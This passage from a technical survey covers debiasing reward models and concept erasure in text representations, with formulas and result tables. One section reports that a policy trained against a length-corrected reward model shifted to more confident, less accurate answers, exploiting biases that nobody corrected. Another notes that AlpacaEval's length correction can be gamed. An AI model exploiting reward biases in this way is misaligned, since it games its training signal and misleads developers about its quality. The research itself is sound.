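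The right α therefore depends on the model, and someone has to choose it using data with known answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) alters individual neurons to reduce five types of bias, and chooses how many to alter for each type by trying 16,807 combinations.

### Accuracy on ordinary preferences

RewardBench2 tests whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score across safety, reasoning and chat. The "combined" column shows the effect of removing position, length, uncertainty and confidence biases together.

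| Reward model | Unmodified | Length removed | Uncertainty removed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 77.9% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

These losses are small, but Fein and colleagues' formal test of "no significant degradation" is lenient because it allows a drop of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

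Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. In one of the Skywork models, the combined removal shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.0. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as a sign that spurious rewards have been removed. The narrowing also matters for training, which usually balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original policy. Dividing all the rewards by four has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by four, so a policy trained on the corrected scores could learn much less unless the developer rescales them.

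Best-of-64 selection is closer to real use. In this test on GSM8K, removing the length bias raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy with the other four reward models changed by 0.2 points or less, because their scores already had little correlation with length among answers to the same question.

### The biases that remained

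Sycophancy was hard to remove. Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models scored it highest on 24% to 63% of the questions that they otherwise ranked correctly. The direction that the researchers removed separated agreement with the user from disagreement, and removing it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, Skywork-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 30.5% to 17.7%, but its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions that it otherwise got wrong, also fell, from 35.9% to 16.0%. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

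One possible explanation is that agreement with a correct claim and agreement with an incorrect one lie along nearly the same direction, so no projection can remove one and keep the other. In a further test, linear probes were poor at telling the two apart, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing.

For style, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and how typical an answer was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a linear fix, but their evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. After they projected out a single direction, a new probe's score for style fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it did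 for length. Style may therefore be easier to erase than they suggest, though erasing it could still make the reward models worse at judging content.

### Correcting only the score

For automated judges that are open models, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for bias directions at every layer, using only pairs in which the biased wording shifted the judge's score. Many judges are closed models, though, so outsiders can't see their activations and can correct only their scores. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each pair of answers, and the model's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answer.

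Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ·tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions again. Suppose the other two terms cancel, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, which gives a 65% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 50%.

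The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. One GPT-4 version originally scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail, but with the correction it scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement in agreement with people is likely but not certain.

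Dubois and colleagues also found that someone can game the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the failures to length and discounts them. This is the least-squares problem again, because the trick deliberately correlates quality with length. It raised the score of one set of GPT-4 outputs from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a mild limit on the size of φ brought that down to 12.2%.

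Later work found further weaknesses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that the method adjusts the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts, and that some rankings depend on the choice of length control. For example, with Haiku as the judge, Flash-Lite beat Flash on answers of matched length, but the logistic adjustment put Flash ahead.

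A correction fitted across many prompts can also leave bias among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues compared their method, which removes a direction, with Huang and colleagues' locally weighted regression, which estimates the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the regression cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Best-of-64 selection, however, compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average was 0.116 after the regression, slightly above the uncorrected 0.10, while removing the direction brought it to 0.035. On GSM8K, the regression lowered best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. Fein and colleagues were testing their own method against a competing one, but the correlations across and within prompts do measure different things.

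### Training on a corrected reward

Selection only picks from answers that the policy already writes, whereas training changes the policy, which can then exploit a bias that nobody corrected. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork-Llama-8B with a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. However, the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

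Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already give higher scores to answers without it. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof constructs cases that look identical on the test set and differ only in the starting policy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to tell whether a bias was removed or moved. They propose optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, or running best-of-N with them, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. The training experiment used a plain length penalty, so it does not show whether removing a direction from the activations would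 cause the same shift.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) address several biases at once. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they learn a direction and reduce the reward head's dependence on it as much as they can without exceeding a set loss of accuracy. For each new dataset, they apply the corrections for the attributes that most affect the scores. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. Policies trained on one of the corrected models were less verbose and less sycophantic, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their overall quality as similar. The policies could still have lost some helpful agreement, as Fein and colleagues found, without a drop in that overall rating.

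### When the longer answer is better

All these methods need some assumption about how much length should affect reward. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested what a GPT-4 judge was rewarding. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate, while detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. The judge was therefore rewarding information, which usually takes more words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, concedes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target.

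A fixed length penalty lowers the score as much for a useful paragraph as for equally long padding. Locally weighted regression also subtracts the reward that long answers get for useful detail. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has the same limitation, and Dubois and colleagues describe the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption. In the worked example, if the longer answer won because it covered more of the question, the right figure was 65%, not 50%. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference of similar length. This avoids the regression, but a longer answer still gets little credit for its extra information because its reference is longer too.

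Removing a direction works better when the examples used to build it hold quality fixed. In the GSM8K experiment, both answers in a pair were correct, so the direction contained little about correctness, and long correct answers won more often after removal in the newer models. But the verbose rewrites also added explanation, so removal would probably also shrink the reward for useful explanation. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built the direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, without checking their quality. If the longest answers were also better, the direction includes some of that quality. *BiasReducer* chooses its corrections without data on which answers people preferred, so it can't determine whether a strong link between length and reward in a new dataset is a bias. Its accuracy limit guards against mistaken corrections only on the data used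 to build them.

*CoLD* (2025) describes adaptive length bias mitigation, which splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and recombines them with weights that depend on the question. The weights can then keep the reward for length when a user asks for a full explanation and remove it when a user asks for a date. This works only if the weights reflect how much detail each user wants.

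## Erasing gender and part of speech from text representations

Concept erasure aims to change a set of representations so that nobody can predict a labelled property from them, while preserving as much other information as possible. This is a stricter goal than debiasing a reward model, which succeeds if the model's scores become fairer.

### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

The first work of this kind dealt with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words and are similar for words used in similar contexts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) aims to make neutral words such as "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she", while keeping legitimate associations such as that between "man" and "father". The method takes the differences between the vectors of word pairs such as "woman" and "man", finds the few directions that account for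 most of the variation in these differences, and projects those directions out of the vectors.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this kind of debiasing mostly hides gender information. "Nurse" may now be equally far from "he" and "she" but still lie close to other words with a female stereotype, so the distances between neutral words still reveal gender. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) later found that a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-biased from female-biased words using the original GloVe vectors, a widely used set of word vectors. Removing up to ten of the 2016 method's directions had no significant effect on the classifier's accuracy.

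### INLP and R-LACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every vector, then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process. One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often still predict gender from other directions.

R-LACE, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, sets up a game between a projection P, which removes k directions, and a linear classifier with weights θ, which tries to predict the label y from the projected vector Px:

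min over θ, max over P: sum of loss(y, θᵀPx)

Training alternates between updating the classifier to lower its loss and updating the projection P to raise it. Projections that remove exactly k directions are hard to search in small steps, so the method lets P remove directions partially during training.

They compared the two methods on short biographies from the web, each labelled with a gender and a profession. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, turned each biography into a vector, which they compressed to 300 dimensions. After each removal, they retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the most common answer would give 53.5% accuracy for gender and 30.0% for profession.

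| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy (linear) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

INLP had to remove a third of the dimensions to bring gender-prediction accuracy down to chance, while R-LACE had to remove only one dimension. Adversarial training, which trains BERT itself to make a gender classifier fail, brought that classifier's accuracy close to chance, but a newly trained classifier recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

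*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses an even simpler method. It projects out the difference between the average male and average female vectors, which is directional ablation with a difference of means. On word vectors, this single projection blocked linear classifiers from predicting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

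### When linear classifiers can only guess

*LEACE* explains why one direction is enough. Let X be a representation and Z its label. A linear predictor computes b + WX, with constants b and weights W. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training objectives for regression and classification. *LEACE* proves that X linearly guards Z exactly when X has the same mean in every class.

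Suppose first that the class means are equal. For a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every input with the mean of its class therefore cannot raise the expected loss:

E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X|Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)]

The last expression is the loss of a predictor that gives every input the same answer. So for every linear predictor there is a constant one that does at least as well.

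For the converse, take two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀, and let p be the share of inputs in class 1. The best constant predictor always answers p. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of a logistic regression, starting from that predictor, is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the means differ, the slope is not zero, so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. A linear predictor then has a lower loss than every constant one, so guardedness requires equal means.

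A linear map therefore erases a concept, in this sense, exactly when it maps the differences between class means to zero. This requires removing one dimension for two classes and at most k − 1 for k classes. The theorem also suggests why the 2016 method failed. A direction built from a few word pairs may be close to the difference of means without matching it, so removing that direction leaves a small gap between the class means. A classifier can use even a small gap to tell the classes apart if the vectors vary little along it.

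### The smallest change that works

Many linear maps send the difference of means to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. For two classes, write δ for the difference of means, μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix, which must be invertible here. The map is then

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

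The general version first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. It then isolates the part of the rescaled data that lies in the space spanned by the rescaled differences of means. Finally, it undoes the rescaling for that part and subtracts the result from x.

Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that the overall mean is zero, and let the total covariance be [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Each coordinate then has a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1. The formula gives

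(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

The second coordinate has a mean of zero in both classes, so it can stay as it is. The new first coordinate can't contain any of x₁, since its mean would then differ between the classes, so it has to be a multiple of x₂. If it is b·x₂, the mean squared change is

E[(x₁ − b·x₂)²] = 2 − 2b + 2b²

The change is smallest at b = ½, where it equals 1.5. Orthogonal projection sets b = 0, which gives a change of 2. LEACE thus replaces x₁ with the best linear guess of x₁ from information unrelated to the class. It solves the same least-squares problem separately for every coordinate, so its change remains the smallest even if some coordinates are weighted more than others.

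The table also includes INLP with a least-squares classifier and a variant of LEACE that uses each input's label. The last column gives the share of the label's variance that a linear fit can explain.

| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Label variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 67% |
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | 1.2 | 7% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 0% |
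| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 0% |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 0% |
| LEACE with known labels | (x₁ − 1, x₂) or (x₁ + 1, x₂) | 1 | 0% |

INLP does badly because it removes the wrong direction. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1), since it uses x₂ to cancel some of the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to the class. Removing that direction leaves the class means slightly apart, and the second round removes the only dimension left. With hundreds of dimensions, INLP makes the same error and loses one more dimension in every round.

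Someone who knows every input's label can erase the concept by shifting each class so that its mean matches the overall mean. This again takes the least-squares residual, with the label as the reference. LEACE needs labels only to fit its map, and can then erase the concept from unlabelled inputs.

In the example, orthogonal projection and LEACE keep the same information because both results depend only on x₂, so a newly trained linear classifier can do equally well on either. LEACE's smaller change matters when the erased vector goes to something already trained, such as the remaining layers of a language model.

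LEACE makes the smallest change on average but not for every input. It turns (0, 4) into the longer vector (2, 4), whereas orthogonal projection leaves (0, 4) unchanged. In early experiments on some language models, activations grew so large at certain layers that the computation failed. *LEACE* solves this by blending the LEACE map with an orthogonal projection whenever the LEACE map would increase the total variance. Any such blend still erases the concept, since both maps send the differences of means to zero.

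### Gender in BERT's biographies

*LEACE* includes a test on the same biographies, again with vectors from BERT's last layer. Afterwards, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this, but LEACE changed the vectors little and ran about a hundred times faster. Without retraining, an existing profession classifier scored 77.3% on the altered vectors, down from 79.3%.

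The researchers also measured the classifier's fairness. For each profession, they calculated the difference between how often the classifier was correct for women and for men, then took the root mean square of these differences. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158.

This rebound is consistent with the theorem because erasure gives all women and all men the same average vector, but female and male nurses can still have different averages. A retrained classifier can use those differences. Since gender and profession are correlated, the erased direction also carries some information about profession. A later method, SPLINCE, is designed to preserve that information.

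### Part of speech at every layer

Erasure can also test whether a model relies on a property. If removing information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) makes a language model much worse at predicting words, the model probably uses that information. The test is reliable only if the eraser removes little else, because losing other information also makes predictions worse.

The first experiment in *LEACE* tested erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time, using either LEACE or an earlier method, INLP. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had little effect on word prediction before layer 8, with the largest drop at layer 11. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions without fully erasing the tags, and its largest effect was at layer 6. Relying on INLP would probably have led to the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. Linear probes are also a poor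 guide to this, because they predict part of speech best from earlier layers, where removing it does little harm.

The second experiment removed part of speech from every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. The researchers fitted a map for the first layer, applied it, computed the next layer's activations from the result, and repeated this for each later layer. They worked in this order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so fitting all the maps on the unaltered model could leave some of the concept behind. They fitted the maps on about 4.2 million tokens and evaluated them on another 4.2 million, using part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger.

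The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The random control projects out a random subspace with as many dimensions as the erased one. SAL is a version of an earlier method that removes the differences of means by orthogonal projection.

| Model | No change | Random | LEACE | SAL |
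|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

*LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The random control is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Removing 17 random dimensions out of 4,096 barely disturbs LLaMA 7B, but the part-of-speech dimensions may hold far more of each activation than random ones do.

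Given the same activations, LEACE and SAL remove exactly the same directions and differ only in how much they disturb the rest. SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, while LEACE raised it by 1.04. More than half of SAL's increase therefore came from disturbing the rest of the activations, and some of LEACE's may have too. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE exceeded 2.66 bits, the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to predict tokens by frequency, so these models probably lost more than that.

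### What the linear guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both classes have mean zero, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged, but a nonlinear classifier can still separate them perfectly because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second.

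Even a linear rule can sometimes predict the class when the class means are equal. Suppose 90% of the inputs in one class have the value 1 and the rest have −9, while the other class has the same values with opposite signs. Both means are zero, so a logistic regression can do no better than a constant. But a rule that assigns values above zero to the first class and the rest to the second is right 90% of the time. The theorem does not cover this rule because counting errors is not a convex loss.

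The biographies show why gender usually survives linear erasure. After R-LACE or LEACE, a linear classifier still recognises the profession in almost four out of five cases. Professions differ in their share of women, so a nonlinear classifier can predict the profession first and then guess the gender from it. Some information about gender has to remain in the vectors as long as they can be used to predict profession this well.

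Experiments confirm that a lot of gender information can remain after erasure. When R-LACE was applied to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell close to 50%, but two nonlinear classifiers, one of them a small neural network, were still over 90% accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing the erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

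Linear erasure can also be applied to a longer list of features computed from each vector, such as products of its entries. A kernel, a measure of similarity between two vectors, makes this possible without computing the features explicitly. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) erased gender from word vectors with several kernels. The erasure protected only against the type of classifier that the method had trained against. When a classifier used the same polynomial kernel and settings as the eraser, its accuracy averaged 59%. A polynomial classifier with other settings scored 98%, and a small neural network scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

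### KRaM and LEOPARD

Later methods try to make the classes overlap completely. KRaM, by Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, trains a neural network to move the vectors. It measures how spread out a set of n vectors with d dimensions is by the number of bits needed to encode them with an error of ε:

R(V) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²)·VVᵀ)

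Here V is the matrix of vectors and I the identity matrix. A second quantity, R(V|K), multiplies each entry of VVᵀ by 1 if the two vectors have the same label and by 0 otherwise, so it measures the spread within classes. Training maximises

R(V|K) − λ·|R(V) − b|

where b is the spread of the original vectors and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes members of the same class apart. Without the second term the whole set would expand, and a nonlinear classifier might still separate the classes. Shrinking the set would mix the classes but destroy other information, so the second term holds the overall spread roughly constant.

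After KRaM was applied to GloVe vectors, a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 52.6%, compared with 86.3% after INLP and 95.5% after R-LACE. To measure how much other information was lost, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how much of each word's nearest half of the vocabulary stayed the same. The overlap was 0.65 for KRaM, 0.85 for INLP and 0.93 for R-LACE, while random vectors would score 0.50. With KRaM, the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.48.

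LEOPARD, by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returns to orthogonal projection but matches the entire distributions of the classes, where LEACE matches only their means. With k(x, x′) for a similarity that decreases with distance, it minimises

average k within class 1 + average k within class 2 − 2 · average k between the classes

If the classes have the same distribution, pairs from different classes are on average as similar as pairs from the same class, and the total is zero. With the Gaussian kernel that LEOPARD uses, the total is zero only if the distributions are the same. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD works better after LEACE has equalised the means, and the table shows results for the combination on the biographies. FaRM is a 2022 method similar to KRaM.

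| Method | Gender accuracy (neural network) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Random guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD with 150 dimensions preserved far more information about profession than KRaM, while classifiers predicted gender from both with about the same accuracy. However, LEOPARD erased less gender information as measured by description length, which is larger when a classifier needs more effort to learn the labels. Saillenfest and Lemberger report 192 kilobits for LEOPARD, 212 for KRaM and 237 for FaRM. Gender was therefore easier to learn from LEOPARD's vectors, even though the final accuracy was no higher.

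All these methods lost at least 14 points of profession accuracy, and part of that loss is unavoidable because profession and gender are correlated. The loss should be smaller when the two properties are unrelated, as it was on a second dataset of tweets with balanced labels for sentiment (happy or sad) and language variety (African-American or Standard American English). KRaM cut accuracy on language variety from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both with 15 dimensions kept, at 57.2% for language variety and 70.2% for sentiment. A linear projection has to discard many dimensions to remove a property that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

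Another type of neural network may still recover a property that one type predicts with low accuracy. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) still describe existing methods as vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Their method changes the vectors gradually and tracks how much other information is lost at each stage. It preserved more of this information than earlier methods for the same degree of erasure. Less was lost with more capable language models, whose representations separate different properties better.

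*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could contain the property in encrypted form, and erasing it is probably at least as hard as reading it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) does derive a nonlinear guarantee for an encoder whose output is independent of the concept but still lets a decoder reconstruct the original when given the concept's value. The guarantee holds only if training achieves that independence, which is hard to verify from a finite sample.

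## Keeping task information that is correlated with the erased concept

Erasing gender from the biographies also lowered accuracy on profession, because the two are correlated and LEACE, the least-distorting linear eraser, computes its map without regard to profession. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a constraint that protects a chosen task. The method, first called SPLICE, was published as SPLINCE, short for "simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation".

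In a toy dataset of biographies, half the people are nurses and half are professors, 90% of the nurses are women, and 90% of the professors are men. Let z be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let y be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. The correlation between z and y is then 0.8. Suppose each biography's vector x is (z, y). Deleting the first coordinate, z, would not erase gender, because anyone could still guess it from y with 90% accuracy.

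### Two constraints at once

Write Cov(x, z) for the vector that lists each coordinate's covariance with gender, and Cov(x, y) for the same with profession. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P that satisfies

P·Cov(x, z) = 0

P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first line is the condition for linear guardedness, since a two-class label has zero covariance with every coordinate exactly when the two class means are equal. The second line requires every coordinate to keep its covariance with profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that this is stricter than preserving a single number such as the vector's length. In the toy dataset, P must map (1, 0.8) to zero and leave (0.8, 1) unchanged.

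### The projection

Many matrices can meet both constraints when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. SPLINCE takes the one with the smallest mean squared change. For one two-class concept and one task label, write δ for Cov(x, z), β for Cov(x, y), Σ for the covariance matrix of x and μ for its mean. The solution is then

u = δ − [δᵀΣ⁻¹β / βᵀΣ⁻¹β]·β

r(x) = x − δ·[uᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [uᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE uses the same formula with δ in place of u. Both methods subtract a multiple of δ from each input and differ only in how they compute the multiple. LEACE computes it from the input's overlap with δ. SPLINCE first removes the part of δ that lies along the task vector β and uses what remains, measuring overlap after rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction. Shifting the input along β then doesn't change the multiple, so the shift is preserved in the output.

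In the toy dataset, the outputs of LEACE and SPLINCE both depend only on t = y − 0.8z, the part of profession that gender cannot linearly predict. LEACE produces (0, t), and SPLINCE produces (0.8t, t)/0.36.

| Group | Share | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| Male nurses | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) | (4, 5) |
| Female professors | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) | (−4, −5) |
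| Male professors | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (−0.44, −0.56) |

After either map, women and men both have an average vector of zero. LEACE lowers the second coordinate's covariance with profession from 1 to 0.36, while SPLINCE keeps it at 1. Keeping it at 1 requires a larger mean squared change, 4.56 compared with LEACE's 1.64, and most of SPLINCE's change is in the two small groups.

No solution exists when δ and β lie on the same line, since P cannot both delete a vector and preserve it. With several classes, the same conflict arises whenever some nonzero combination of the concept's covariance vectors is also a combination of the task's. As δ and β approach the same line, a solution still exists but requires larger changes to the vectors. Let c be the correlation between the best linear guess of gender from the vectors and the best linear guess of profession. SPLINCE's mean squared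 change is 1/(1 − c²) times LEACE's, so the two methods coincide at c = 0, and the ratio is about 50 at c = 0.99.

### Tests against LEACE and earlier erasers

Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with LEACE and earlier methods at several strengths of correlation between the task and the concept. Their benchmarks included the biographies and WinoBias, which tests whether a model can work out which worker a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. They report that SPLINCE removed the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than the other methods did.

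Algebraically, LEACE and SPLINCE should differ for a profession classifier whose least-squares weights are fitted before the erasure and then frozen. LEACE multiplies the covariance between the classifier's score and the true profession by 1 − c², the same factor as in the least-squares loss, so only 2% is left at c = 0.99. SPLINCE preserves all of the covariance at every value of c.

Smaller scores do not necessarily make a classifier less accurate. In the toy dataset, a frozen classifier that labels everyone with a positive second coordinate a nurse is right about all four groups after either erasure. The shrinkage matters more with dozens of professions, because their scores shrink by different amounts and a wrong profession can then score higher than the right one. It also matters in a language model, where smaller differences between logits make predictions less confident.

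### When refitting makes the choice irrelevant

Holstege and colleagues also prove a limit on their own method. If two projections send the same set of vectors to zero, refitting the final linear layer without a penalty on its weights leads to identical predictions. LEACE, SPLINCE and plain orthogonal projection of δ all send the same vectors to zero, so after such a refit they have the same accuracy and the same gap in predictions between men and women. INLP generally removes different directions, so the result doesn't cover it.

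In the toy dataset, a weight of 1 on LEACE's second coordinate gives the score t, and so does a weight of 0.36 on SPLINCE's. A linear layer can compute the same functions from either set of vectors by using different weights. SPLINCE therefore preserves covariance with the task but no more linear information about it than LEACE does.

Most practitioners do penalise large weights to limit overfitting, and the two projections then lead to different results again. Producing the score t takes a squared weight of 1 with LEACE's vectors and 0.08 with SPLINCE's, because SPLINCE stretches the vectors along the direction that matters for the task. A penalty therefore suppresses the task signal less with SPLINCE. The choice of projection also matters when the final layer stays frozen, or when the edit is made in the middle of a network and the later layers are not retrained.

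### The least amplification a linear map needs

The stretching of the male nurses' vectors is unavoidable for any linear map that meets the two constraints. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta and colleagues prove a lower bound for the general case. Let u and v be unit directions for a wanted feature A and an unwanted feature B, with cosine ρ between them. If a linear map P satisfies Pu = u and Pv = 0, then it must lengthen some input by a factor of at least

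1/√(1 − ρ²)

The proof takes three lines. Split u into a part along v and a part along a unit vector s at right angles to v:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s

Apply P to both sides. The left side stays u and the term in v disappears, so

Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²)

Since s and u both have length 1, P lengthens s by exactly the factor in the bound. The factor matters because real activations also vary along s for reasons unrelated to A or B, and P magnifies that variation too.

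| Cosine ρ | Least amplification | Effect on the variance of noise along s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | × 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | × 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | × 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | × 50 |

No linear map meets both requirements when ρ is 1 or −1. In the toy dataset, the vectors (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) have a cosine of 0.976, so the bound is 4.56. SPLINCE lengthens the male nurses' vectors by a factor of 4.53, close to the minimum possible for the worst-affected input.

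Settling for approximate removal helps less than one might hope. Suppose P may lengthen no input by more than a factor K, changes u by at most an error e, and leaves at most a length f of v. Samanta and colleagues show that

e + |ρ|·f ≥ 1 − K·√(1 − ρ²)

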